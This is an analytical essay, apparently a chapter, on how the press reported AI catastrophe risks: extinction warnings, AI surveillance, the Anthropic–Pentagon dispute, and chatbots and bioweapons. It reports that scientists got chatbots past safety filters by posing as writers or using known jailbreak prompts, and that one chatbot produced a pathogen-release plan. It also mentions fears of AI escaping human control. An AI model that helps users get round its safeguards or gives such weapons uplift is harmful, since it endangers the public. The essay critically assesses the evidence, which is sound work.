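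The suspicion about regulation had some basis. Two weeks before the statement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at a Senate subcommittee hearing that a government agency should police AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities". Established companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than new rivals can. But a rule with such a threshold would apply to OpenAI before it applied to any small competitor. The critics' argument fits the misuse warning better than the rogue AI warning. The natural way to keep AI from terrorists is to let only trusted companies control it, and the signatories' companies would expect to be among them. Preventing companies from losing control of their own systems would instead mean restricting the signatories' companies.

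Commercial self-interest cannot explain all the signatures. Hinton had just left Google, and the signatories included philosophers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons who had no AI products to sell. Meta's leaders did not sign, although Meta was competing in the same market. A self-interested warning can still be correct, so suspicion about the executives who signed is a better reason to look for independent evidence than to dismiss the claim.

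### Sunak's speech

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quickly shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Speaking to reporters, he began with AI's benefits, such as new antibiotics and helping paralysed people to walk. He added that people would be concerned by reports of "existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted them to be reassured.

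Sunak gave the warning himself in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the official text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he first said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He then said that terrorist groups could use AI to spread "fear and destruction", and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. After these risks, he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He went straight on to the extinction statement, which he introduced with the word "Indeed".

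Sunak listed the dangers from more to less likely. He did not claim that terrorists with AI could kill everyone. He linked extinction to the loss of control, a risk he said people did not need to lose sleep over "right now" and some experts thought would never happen. Weapons and terrorism may have come first because his office had just published an analysis of AI's risks that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He separated these dangers from loss of control more clearly than most of the May coverage had.

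Some reporters preserved the structure of Sunak's speech. Sandle's *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (2023), for Reuters, covered weapons, then fear, then the worst case, in which AI might "escape human control". The BBC's account, which the Fijian broadcaster FBC News reprinted as *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023), also put weapons before loss of control. Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), in the Spectator, went straight to superintelligence and extinction and suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for Sunak.

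Other reports merged the two dangers. Cooke's (2023) GB News headline, *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, continued with "threat from chemical weapons and terror attacks". The article mentioned the loss of control, but anyone who read only the headline would assume that the extinction risk came from terrorists.

The most consequential cut was in the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). The article opened with extinction, quoted Sunak's passages on weapons, terrorists and criminals, and then went directly to "Indeed, to quote the statement", omitting his sentence about losing control of AI. As a result, "Indeed" links human extinction to fraud and child sexual abuse. Every quoted sentence is close to the official text, but together they make a different argument because the article leaves out the only cause Sunak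 gave for extinction.

The same article has terrorists spreading "fear and disruption", where the official text has "destruction". This may not be the newspaper's error. Spyro (2023), in the Daily Express article *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons*, quoted Sunak as saying that people must not "put our heads in the sand", and so did the BBC, but the official text has "bury". Reporters may have worked from an advance copy, or Sunak may have departed from his script. The Express headline is in quotation marks but is looser than Sunak's claim that AI could make such weapons "easier to build", which would still leave most of the work to the builder.

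Sunak responded by announcing an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". He said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", so any executives who had signed in May hoping for rules that would keep out their competitors did not get them from him.

### What Americans thought of the statement

The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Three days after the statement, Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, began asking people about the 22-word statement itself. It recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to take part in studies, and used 2,407 responses from 2 and 3 June. It adjusted the results to match the American adult population by age, sex, race, education, income, party and state.

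By its estimate, 59 per cent of American adults agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58 per cent were in favour and 22 per cent opposed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical, but a majority of every age group supported it, even though many people had probably first heard the idea that week. The adjustment cannot correct for every way in which Prolific's volunteers differ from the public, though weighting the answers by how often people use the internet made little difference.

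Agreeing with the statement committed respondents to nothing, and most were not very worried. In June, about 68 per cent said they worried at most "only a little bit" in daily life about AI's negative effects, compared with 71 per cent in April. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The statement and its headlines had little effect on people's everyday worry, at least within a few days.

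Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, but that was high because a minority gave very large numbers. Half of the population would say 15 per cent or less, the most common answer was around 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people said there was no chance at all. In the April survey, when the answers were in words, an estimated 66 per cent had chosen "not at all likely". Opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in seven weeks while worry barely changed. The change from words to numbers probably explains most of the difference, and Rethink Priorities expected such answers to depend heavily on how the question is put.

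The survey does not show whether people who agreed were thinking of a terrorist, a dictator or a robot. The reasons people gave for disagreeing offer some clues.

For a follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the researchers recruited another 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. CAIS is the Center's abbreviation. They sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason:

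| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other problems matter more. This was partly a reaction to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which many respondents rejected. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the signatories had left out. Among respondents older than the median age, 27.8 per cent gave this reason, compared with 43.3 per cent of the younger ones. Some of the people who gave it might well support action on AI, since they were objecting to a ranking. A warning without the comparison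 might have won them over, although it might also have seemed less serious to everyone else.

Most respondents who thought AI could not cause human extinction were thinking of an AI acting on its own. They wrote that a computer has no emotions and so no reason to take over, that it does only what people program it to do, or that somebody could switch it off. These arguments address the warning about rogue AI but not the one about misuse, because a terrorist could use an AI that has no emotions. Only a few respondents separated the two warnings. One thought that governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue AI, and another called AI a tool that could do harm without causing extinction. Some people therefore disagreed with the statement while fearing misuse, and the survey results group them with those who saw no danger.

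David Moss, who wrote the follow-up, warned that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions and that he had not weighted this sample to represent the country. One of the first readers to comment misread his figures and was surprised that only 23 per cent of people disbelieved in the extinction risk. Moss pointed out that this was 23 per cent of those who disagreed with the statement.

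## Mass surveillance and the fear of permanent tyranny

The BBC's report on the extinction statement listed AI surveillance by repressive regimes as one of several disaster scenarios. The argument behind this scenario concerns permanent tyranny rather than extinction, since a government that watches its people has no obvious reason to kill them all.

### How a regime might become permanent

Past police states needed huge numbers of people to listen to telephone calls, read letters and make arrests. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could take over much of this work, so that a small group could control a whole population without recruiting millions of citizens. They also imagine a government using AI to censor, by offering a "fact-checking" AI that corrects common mistakes but gives false answers about human rights abuses.

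Power would then gather in few hands, because advanced AI needs data centres, computing power and vast amounts of data, which few organisations have. Whoever controlled the systems could use them to find dissenters, spread propaganda and direct autonomous weapons at anyone who resisted. Opposition would be very hard by this stage. Regimes have often fallen at weak moments such as the death of a dictator, but Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI, which does not die, could carry such a regime through them. Moral progress might stop too. They point out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed views that many people now find abhorrent.

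An AI that goes on governing after a dictator's death is hard to describe as a tool. It would still be doing what a bad actor wanted, but there might be nobody alive who could change its instructions. The people living under it would see little difference between misuse and rogue AI.

None of these steps requires mass death, so the danger is existential only in the researchers' broad sense. Hendrycks and colleagues also hedge, writing that small groups could lock in their control "perhaps permanently". Reports about extinction included the idea under the name "value lock-in", one of the eight dangers listed on the Center for AI Safety's website.

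The Center for AI Safety has since written a shorter summary of the argument that leaves out the dictator's death. The Center writes that governments might use AI to infringe civil liberties and quell dissent, and it hints at permanence only by remarking that AI might "perpetuate any ongoing moral catastrophes". A journalist who read only that summary would read about familiar kinds of repression and find no reason to think they would last for ever.

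### Could such a regime last?

Surveillance states have fallen before. East Germany's secret police kept files on millions of people, yet in November 1989 border guards let crowds through the Berlin Wall instead of shooting at them, and the regime soon collapsed.

The example also shows how much such regimes depend on human obedience. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, writes that there are often limits to how inhumane the people who carry out a dictator's orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove those limits. But the ruler would need AI systems that obeyed him completely for decades, and alignment researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that.

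Other countries might also overthrow the regime or outlast it, but Amodei argues that a country far ahead in AI might conquer the rest. Nuclear weapons might deter it, but he suggests that its AI could locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that its rivals never had a clear moment to retaliate. Rivals could build defences, but he thinks they would need comparably powerful AI, and the leading country could use its AI to design the next generation and pull further ahead. Even a balance of power might not help, because each power could still oppress its own people, as the rival empires do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

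Amodei admits that some of these feats may be impossible, and nobody could confirm that a regime was permanent. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for fifty years would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe as the researchers define it.

Surveillance already harms people. Amodei mentions that China uses AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It can hardly matter to a Uyghur under surveillance whether the system might last forever, and listing surveillance among speculative disasters may make it look like a problem for later. Defenders can reply that the same limits would address both the present harm and the future danger. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use as little monitoring as safety allows and never to use it against dissent, which would help people today. The claim that surveillance could make tyranny permanent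 matters mainly when somebody has to rank this danger against pandemics or nuclear war.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei's essay, published on 26 January 2026, is about 20,000 words long. After discussing individuals and small groups who might use AI to cause mass destruction, he writes that people should also worry, "likely substantially more so", about the misuse of AI to seize power. He explains in a footnote that a weak attacker can cause destruction if defence is much harder than attack, but seizing power means overcoming everyone else, so those most likely to do it are already powerful.

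He names four tools that favour autocracies: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He writes that a powerful enough system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never shown their disagreement.

He then ranks the possible culprits. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres. AI companies come last, and he finds it "somewhat awkward" to name them because he heads one.

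He wants democracies to stop selling China chips and chip-making equipment, and to use AI in their own defence. He also wants democratic governments to accept a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would support new civil liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment, because existing American law has gaps. The government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the constitution, and AI would make such recordings usable for the first time. He also thinks the world should consider treating large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity.

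Journalists stressed different parts of the essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, told Fortune readers that the remedies were more worth reading than the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed job losses first among his specific warnings, though Amodei discusses them only after the security risks, and listed AI with the power of a nation-state second. The technology site The Decoder presented the limits on democracies as his central thesis, under the headline *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The headline fairly describes one part of the essay, but someone who read only that would not learn that Amodei was more worried about the Chinese Communist Party.

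### The dispute with the Defense Department

Within weeks Amodei was publicly arguing with the US government about these limits. Anthropic was supplying Claude to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Department now insisted on "any lawful use". He wrote that it had threatened to drop Anthropic, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force the change under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude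 as a danger and the other as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to act lawfully therefore did not rule out the surveillance he feared.

In his January essay, his main fear about autonomous weapons was that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In February his main argument against them was that today's AI is too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He still warned of risks to fundamental liberties, but he did not mention permanent tyranny. He used the word "existential" only to describe the importance of using AI to defend democracies.

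The Department denied that it wanted to do either thing. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said on social media that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, the German broadcaster DW reported. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "surveillance" and "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Department's latest compromise included "legalese" that would let it ignore the limits at will.

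Some reports made the Department's demand sound broader than it was. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) described a demand for "unrestricted use", and Hendrix (2026) wrote in *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* that the Pentagon wanted AI that could fight wars "without limits". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also demanded "full, unrestricted access", but for every "LAWFUL" purpose, in a post reproduced in Nguyen's *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Leaving out "lawful" matters because the two sides were arguing about whether the law was a sufficient limit.

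Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) confirmed that talks had failed over the two exceptions. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the announcement a "power play" and noted that hours later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

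The formal decision of 3 March rested on two laws, and courts have reached opposite results on them. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Both headlines are accurate, since the laws differ. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and, in the majority's reading, does not require hostile intent.

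The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority in Washington thought the government issued the order because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

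The government's evidence in Washington included cases where Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that it had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

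Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government opposed the request. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges were deciding what counts as a supply chain risk and whether the government had violated the constitution, so their rulings do not settle whether anyone planned to use Claude to watch Americans.

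### Who the bad actor is

| Account | Main bad actor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | The Chinese Communist Party, then democracies | Keep chips from China, arm democracies with AI, limit its use at home |
| The Decoder | Democratic governments | Limits on their own use of AI |
| Amodei's February statement | The reader's own government, if the reader is American | Contract limits on what Claude may do |
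| Hegseth's post | Anthropic | Access for every lawful purpose, or exclusion |

These remedies conflict. Someone who mainly fears the Chinese government will want the American armed forces to have the best AI available, while someone who fears those forces turning on their own people will want to restrict what they receive. If the danger is a company with too much power, letting it decide which military uses are acceptable makes things worse. Hendrycks and colleagues want a democratically accountable body to control the most dangerous systems, and the Department could have quoted them against Anthropic.

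Anthropic's interests are also mixed. A ban on chip sales would hold back its Chinese competitors, but Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and its refusal in February put its government business at risk.

The Department's strongest argument is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and Amodei accepts that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's strongest argument is that a promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law permits the surveillance. Congress could settle much of this by restricting the purchase and analysis of Americans' data. Such a law would also be a stronger safeguard than a contract, which the Department can avoid by hiring another supplier.

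The limits Anthropic asked for would not protect people outside the United States from surveillance, since Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The essay offers them more, because in it he proposes an international taboo.

### Public opinion

The Democratic senator Chris Coons said in a statement, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), that "vast majorities" of Americans supported both of Anthropic's limits. He may be right, but a senator's opinion is no substitute for a poll. A poll could also easily miss the disagreement, because the Department said it had no interest in mass surveillance either, so people on both sides of the dispute could say they opposed it. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the government should be allowed to use AI to analyse personal data it has legally bought, and whether Congress, the Department or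 the company should decide. They would also have to name who is doing the watching, because "AI surveillance" could make one person think of the Chinese state and another of the local police.

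## Chatbots and biological weapons: news reports against the evidence

Three months after Amodei published his January 2026 essay, a New York Times article about chatbots quoted a passage from it in which he called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". The article said this risk outweighed the others he had described, including threats to democracy. But in that passage he was comparing biology only with other ways individuals and small groups might cause mass destruction, and the misuse of AI to seize power worried him more.

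Articles about chatbots and biological weapons often treat three claims as one. The mildest is that AI gives people dangerous information. A stronger claim is that AI enables someone to carry out an attack they otherwise could not, and the strongest is that such an attack could end humanity. A chatbot transcript can support the first claim. To show that AI enables an attack, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who do not. Whether an attack could kill everyone depends mostly on how diseases spread and how people respond to them.

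### The New York Times report

*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (Dance, 29 April 2026) opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot produced a plan for making a well-known pathogen resistant to treatment and releasing it on a large public transport system. Relman said the chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning" he found chilling, and he went for a walk to clear his head. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

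Scientists also gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations, some with chatbots that anyone could use. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist. Another scientist, who remained anonymous, asked a Google tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. The instructions were not entirely accurate, but he thought they could still help someone with bad intentions.

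The newspaper left out the pathogen's name and other details at Relman's request, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. Esvelt withheld some conversations he thought too dangerous to share. These sensible precautions leave readers unable to judge how good the advice was. The newspaper partly made up for this by showing the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

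The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the newspaper disclosed that it has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The Malaysian newspaper The Star kept both the replies and the disclosure when it reprinted the article as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

The transcripts are good evidence that chatbots give out information that alarms experts, but much weaker evidence that a terrorist could use it, because most of the people asking were scientists who knew what to ask and could spot mistakes. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, asked whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. He was more concerned about experienced users.

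The article also described the case of a doctor whom Indian police arrested in August 2025 and accused of trying to make the poison ricin for the Islamic State group. An investigator said the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that the information was already online. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article, noted that it was unclear whether the AI's answers had made any difference.

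The article does not mention extinction. Dance wrote that an effective biological weapon could kill millions of people, but that most experts still thought a major catastrophe unlikely, and that the few dozen biological attacks since 1970 had been fairly small. Some of the transcripts were about harm to farm animals or crops. One subheading in The Star, "Historically catastrophic", is a chatbot's phrase for a threat to the cattle industry, but most people skimming the page would take it to mean a human plague.

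### How other outlets retold it

The headlines became stronger as the story spread. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) included the line "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons", which suggests that the public is already learning this from chatbots. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2026) ran its account of Relman's safety test under the headline "Chatbots Do Biological Warfare".

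Some of this wording presented the chatbot as the bad actor. *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests* said chatbots had "bypassed safety protocols". In the original article, it was mainly people who got round the safeguards, by posing as somebody else or using prompts known to defeat the filters, although ChatGPT once gave an answer after warning that it would not. Relman's remark about deviousness encourages the same reading. Readers who see it in a short summary may imagine a machine that wants to kill people, but Relman was describing his own shock, and his job was to ask for plans to kill people.

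Other outlets were more careful. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) called the transport plan a "hypothetical release scenario". Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* and the translation in Argentina's La Nación, *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, both kept the point that a major attack remains unlikely. *Qué se sabe de los bots de IA*, an explainer in Chile's La Tercera, kept Palacios's watch and added that making an effective weapon takes practical experience.

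In July the Wall Street Journal published a similar investigation, which The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* (2026) summarised for its own readers.

### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025 AI systems were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner do laboratory work.

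Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices with biology lab work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading chatbots of the time (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease, gave participants goals but no instructions, and switched off the chatbots' safety filters.

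Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). We can learn almost nothing from a difference of one person. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Chance could explain even that gap. The AI users also tended to get further through the steps before they stopped.

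Because so few people finished, the researchers ran a second analysis, which they had not planned, pooling the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are reasonably consistent with any effect in that range, from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The researchers put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent.

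A trial this small could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore better at ruling out a huge advantage for beginners with 2025 chatbots than at showing there was none. The New York Times referred to research "backed by AI companies" and told readers that chatbots are not "particularly helpful" with the complex tasks needed to make a virus. The research was almost certainly this trial, which an industry body had helped to fund, and its results don't support so firm a claim. Unlike most errors in such coverage, this one made the danger sound smaller.

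The trial also made some things easier than they would be in a real attack, and others harder. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials themselves, and were given simplified versions of some tasks. But they could not ask another person for help and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

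Participants' impressions of AI were also a poor guide to its usefulness. Over the weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it less useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Experts also overestimated how many beginners would finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records before the results came out. Those surveyed forecast that 27 per cent would finish with AI and 12 per cent without it. Their error is a good reason not to treat an expert's alarm at a transcript as a measurement of danger.

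### Newer models and skilled users

Studies of tasks done on computers give a more worrying picture. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the tasks did not involve handling living cells. The AI systems often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners may not have been getting as much out of them as they could.

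No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which reread the 2025 participants' chats. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Many people had attributed the trial's result to "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If bad advice was also part of the problem, better models should help beginners more, but only a new trial can test that prediction and show how much of the difficulty would remain.

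Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Palacios's watch is evidence for the opposite view. The trial partly supports both views, since most participants failed at the whole process but more than half learned to keep cells alive without a teacher.

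The trial did not include skilled users, who are a separate problem. Filippa Lentzos, who helped to write the 2022 comment about AI-designed poisons, told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it, as Digi24 reported. On this view, organisations with laboratories and trained scientists are the first concern. There is less evidence that AI would greatly help a lone terrorist, although the lone terrorist makes a better story.

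### What developers mean by "cannot rule out"

AI companies test their models against danger levels they define themselves. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical threat. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for a High model as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

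In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic reasoned similarly about a more skilled user. The company wrote that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated researcher do dangerous work. For current models, it said "we cannot make that same assurance", and it had put stronger safeguards on recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, "out of an abundance of caution".

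When a company says it cannot rule out a danger, it is describing the limits of its tests. Earlier models failed these tests, which was evidence that they were harmless. As models improve, they start to pass, and the company loses that evidence before it has any evidence that they are dangerous. Taking precautions at that point makes sense, but readers may see the precautions as proof that the danger already exists.

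A news report can make uncertain evidence seem settled without stating anything false. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article, Volz wrote that Anthropic's older models were "not yet able" to assist meaningfully with dangerous research, and that current ones "are more able" to complete complex scientific work. Both statements are fair to Anthropic. But Volz left out the company's admission that the evidence about current models was uncertain, so a reader would naturally conclude that they can assist meaningfully with dangerous research.

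### What Anthropic found

The September report covered cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons as well as biology. In the part on biology, Anthropic described five cases of scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It named no countries, institutions or individuals.

| Research | What Claude did | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | A safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application; Claude later helped to edit research documents | Vaccines and treatments |
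| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning and data analysis over several weeks | Early warning of a natural pandemic |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Weakened viruses, which are useful for vaccines |
| Animal venoms | Helped to build a catalogue and a tool for designing new molecules | Painkillers and other medicines |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Helped with redesign and with progress reports | Medicines |

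The chikungunya work looked suspicious partly because the researchers planned to do it at a military institute. But Anthropic wrote that they were working scientists and "we do not assert that they intended harm". The same knowledge can help someone weaken a virus for a vaccine or make it more dangerous. Asking the scientists would not settle the matter either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

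Headlines that used "biological weapons" made the users sound more sinister than Anthropic had claimed, and those that used "blocked" made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", dropping the words "could support". Volz wrote of "several potential plots", and WDBO, an American radio station, carried an Associated Press story about "efforts by bad actors". Readers of that story could easily miss that some of the scientists might have been working on medicines.

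Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had "blocked five concerning chats", but only the chikungunya case began with a blocked request. Claude helped in the other four, and Anthropic acted against the accounts later. The filters did limit the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mostly clerical. But they let the venom and toxin work through, largely because Anthropic had built them to keep beginners away from known weapons.

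According to the subheading on an Australian site's version of Volz's article, Anthropic's uncertainty had led it "to shut down the work". Anthropic actually shut down accounts, and in the chikungunya case the operator of the service the researchers used was back within days and the research continued.

Combs (2026) had a similarly strong headline in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, but kept "could support" in his first sentence. He also quoted a social media critic who complained that the media repeat claims from Anthropic that nobody can verify. The complaint is partly justified, because outsiders cannot examine the chats or identify the scientists. Volz reported that two former government officials had reviewed the report before publication, but they saw what Anthropic chose to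 show them.

Those reviewers went further than the company. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence does not show that the users were developing weapons, though Weber may know more about such programmes than Anthropic does. He also said the United States must keep these models from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. Anthropic had not named any country in the biological cases, so readers might wrongly think he was naming the countries involved.

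Anthropic itself concluded, more modestly, that the cases showed scientists linked to states of concern getting round its controls to do research that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. It did not consider them evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". In a month of activity associated with such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

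The company wants to offer its most advanced biological tools only to users it has checked. Weber and Esvelt also favour limiting access to approved people. Such checks would be more useful against the people in the five cases than a filter that cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher. But a private company would then decide which scientists are trustworthy, and sceptics worry that tighter limits would slow the search for new drugs.

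### From an attack to extinction

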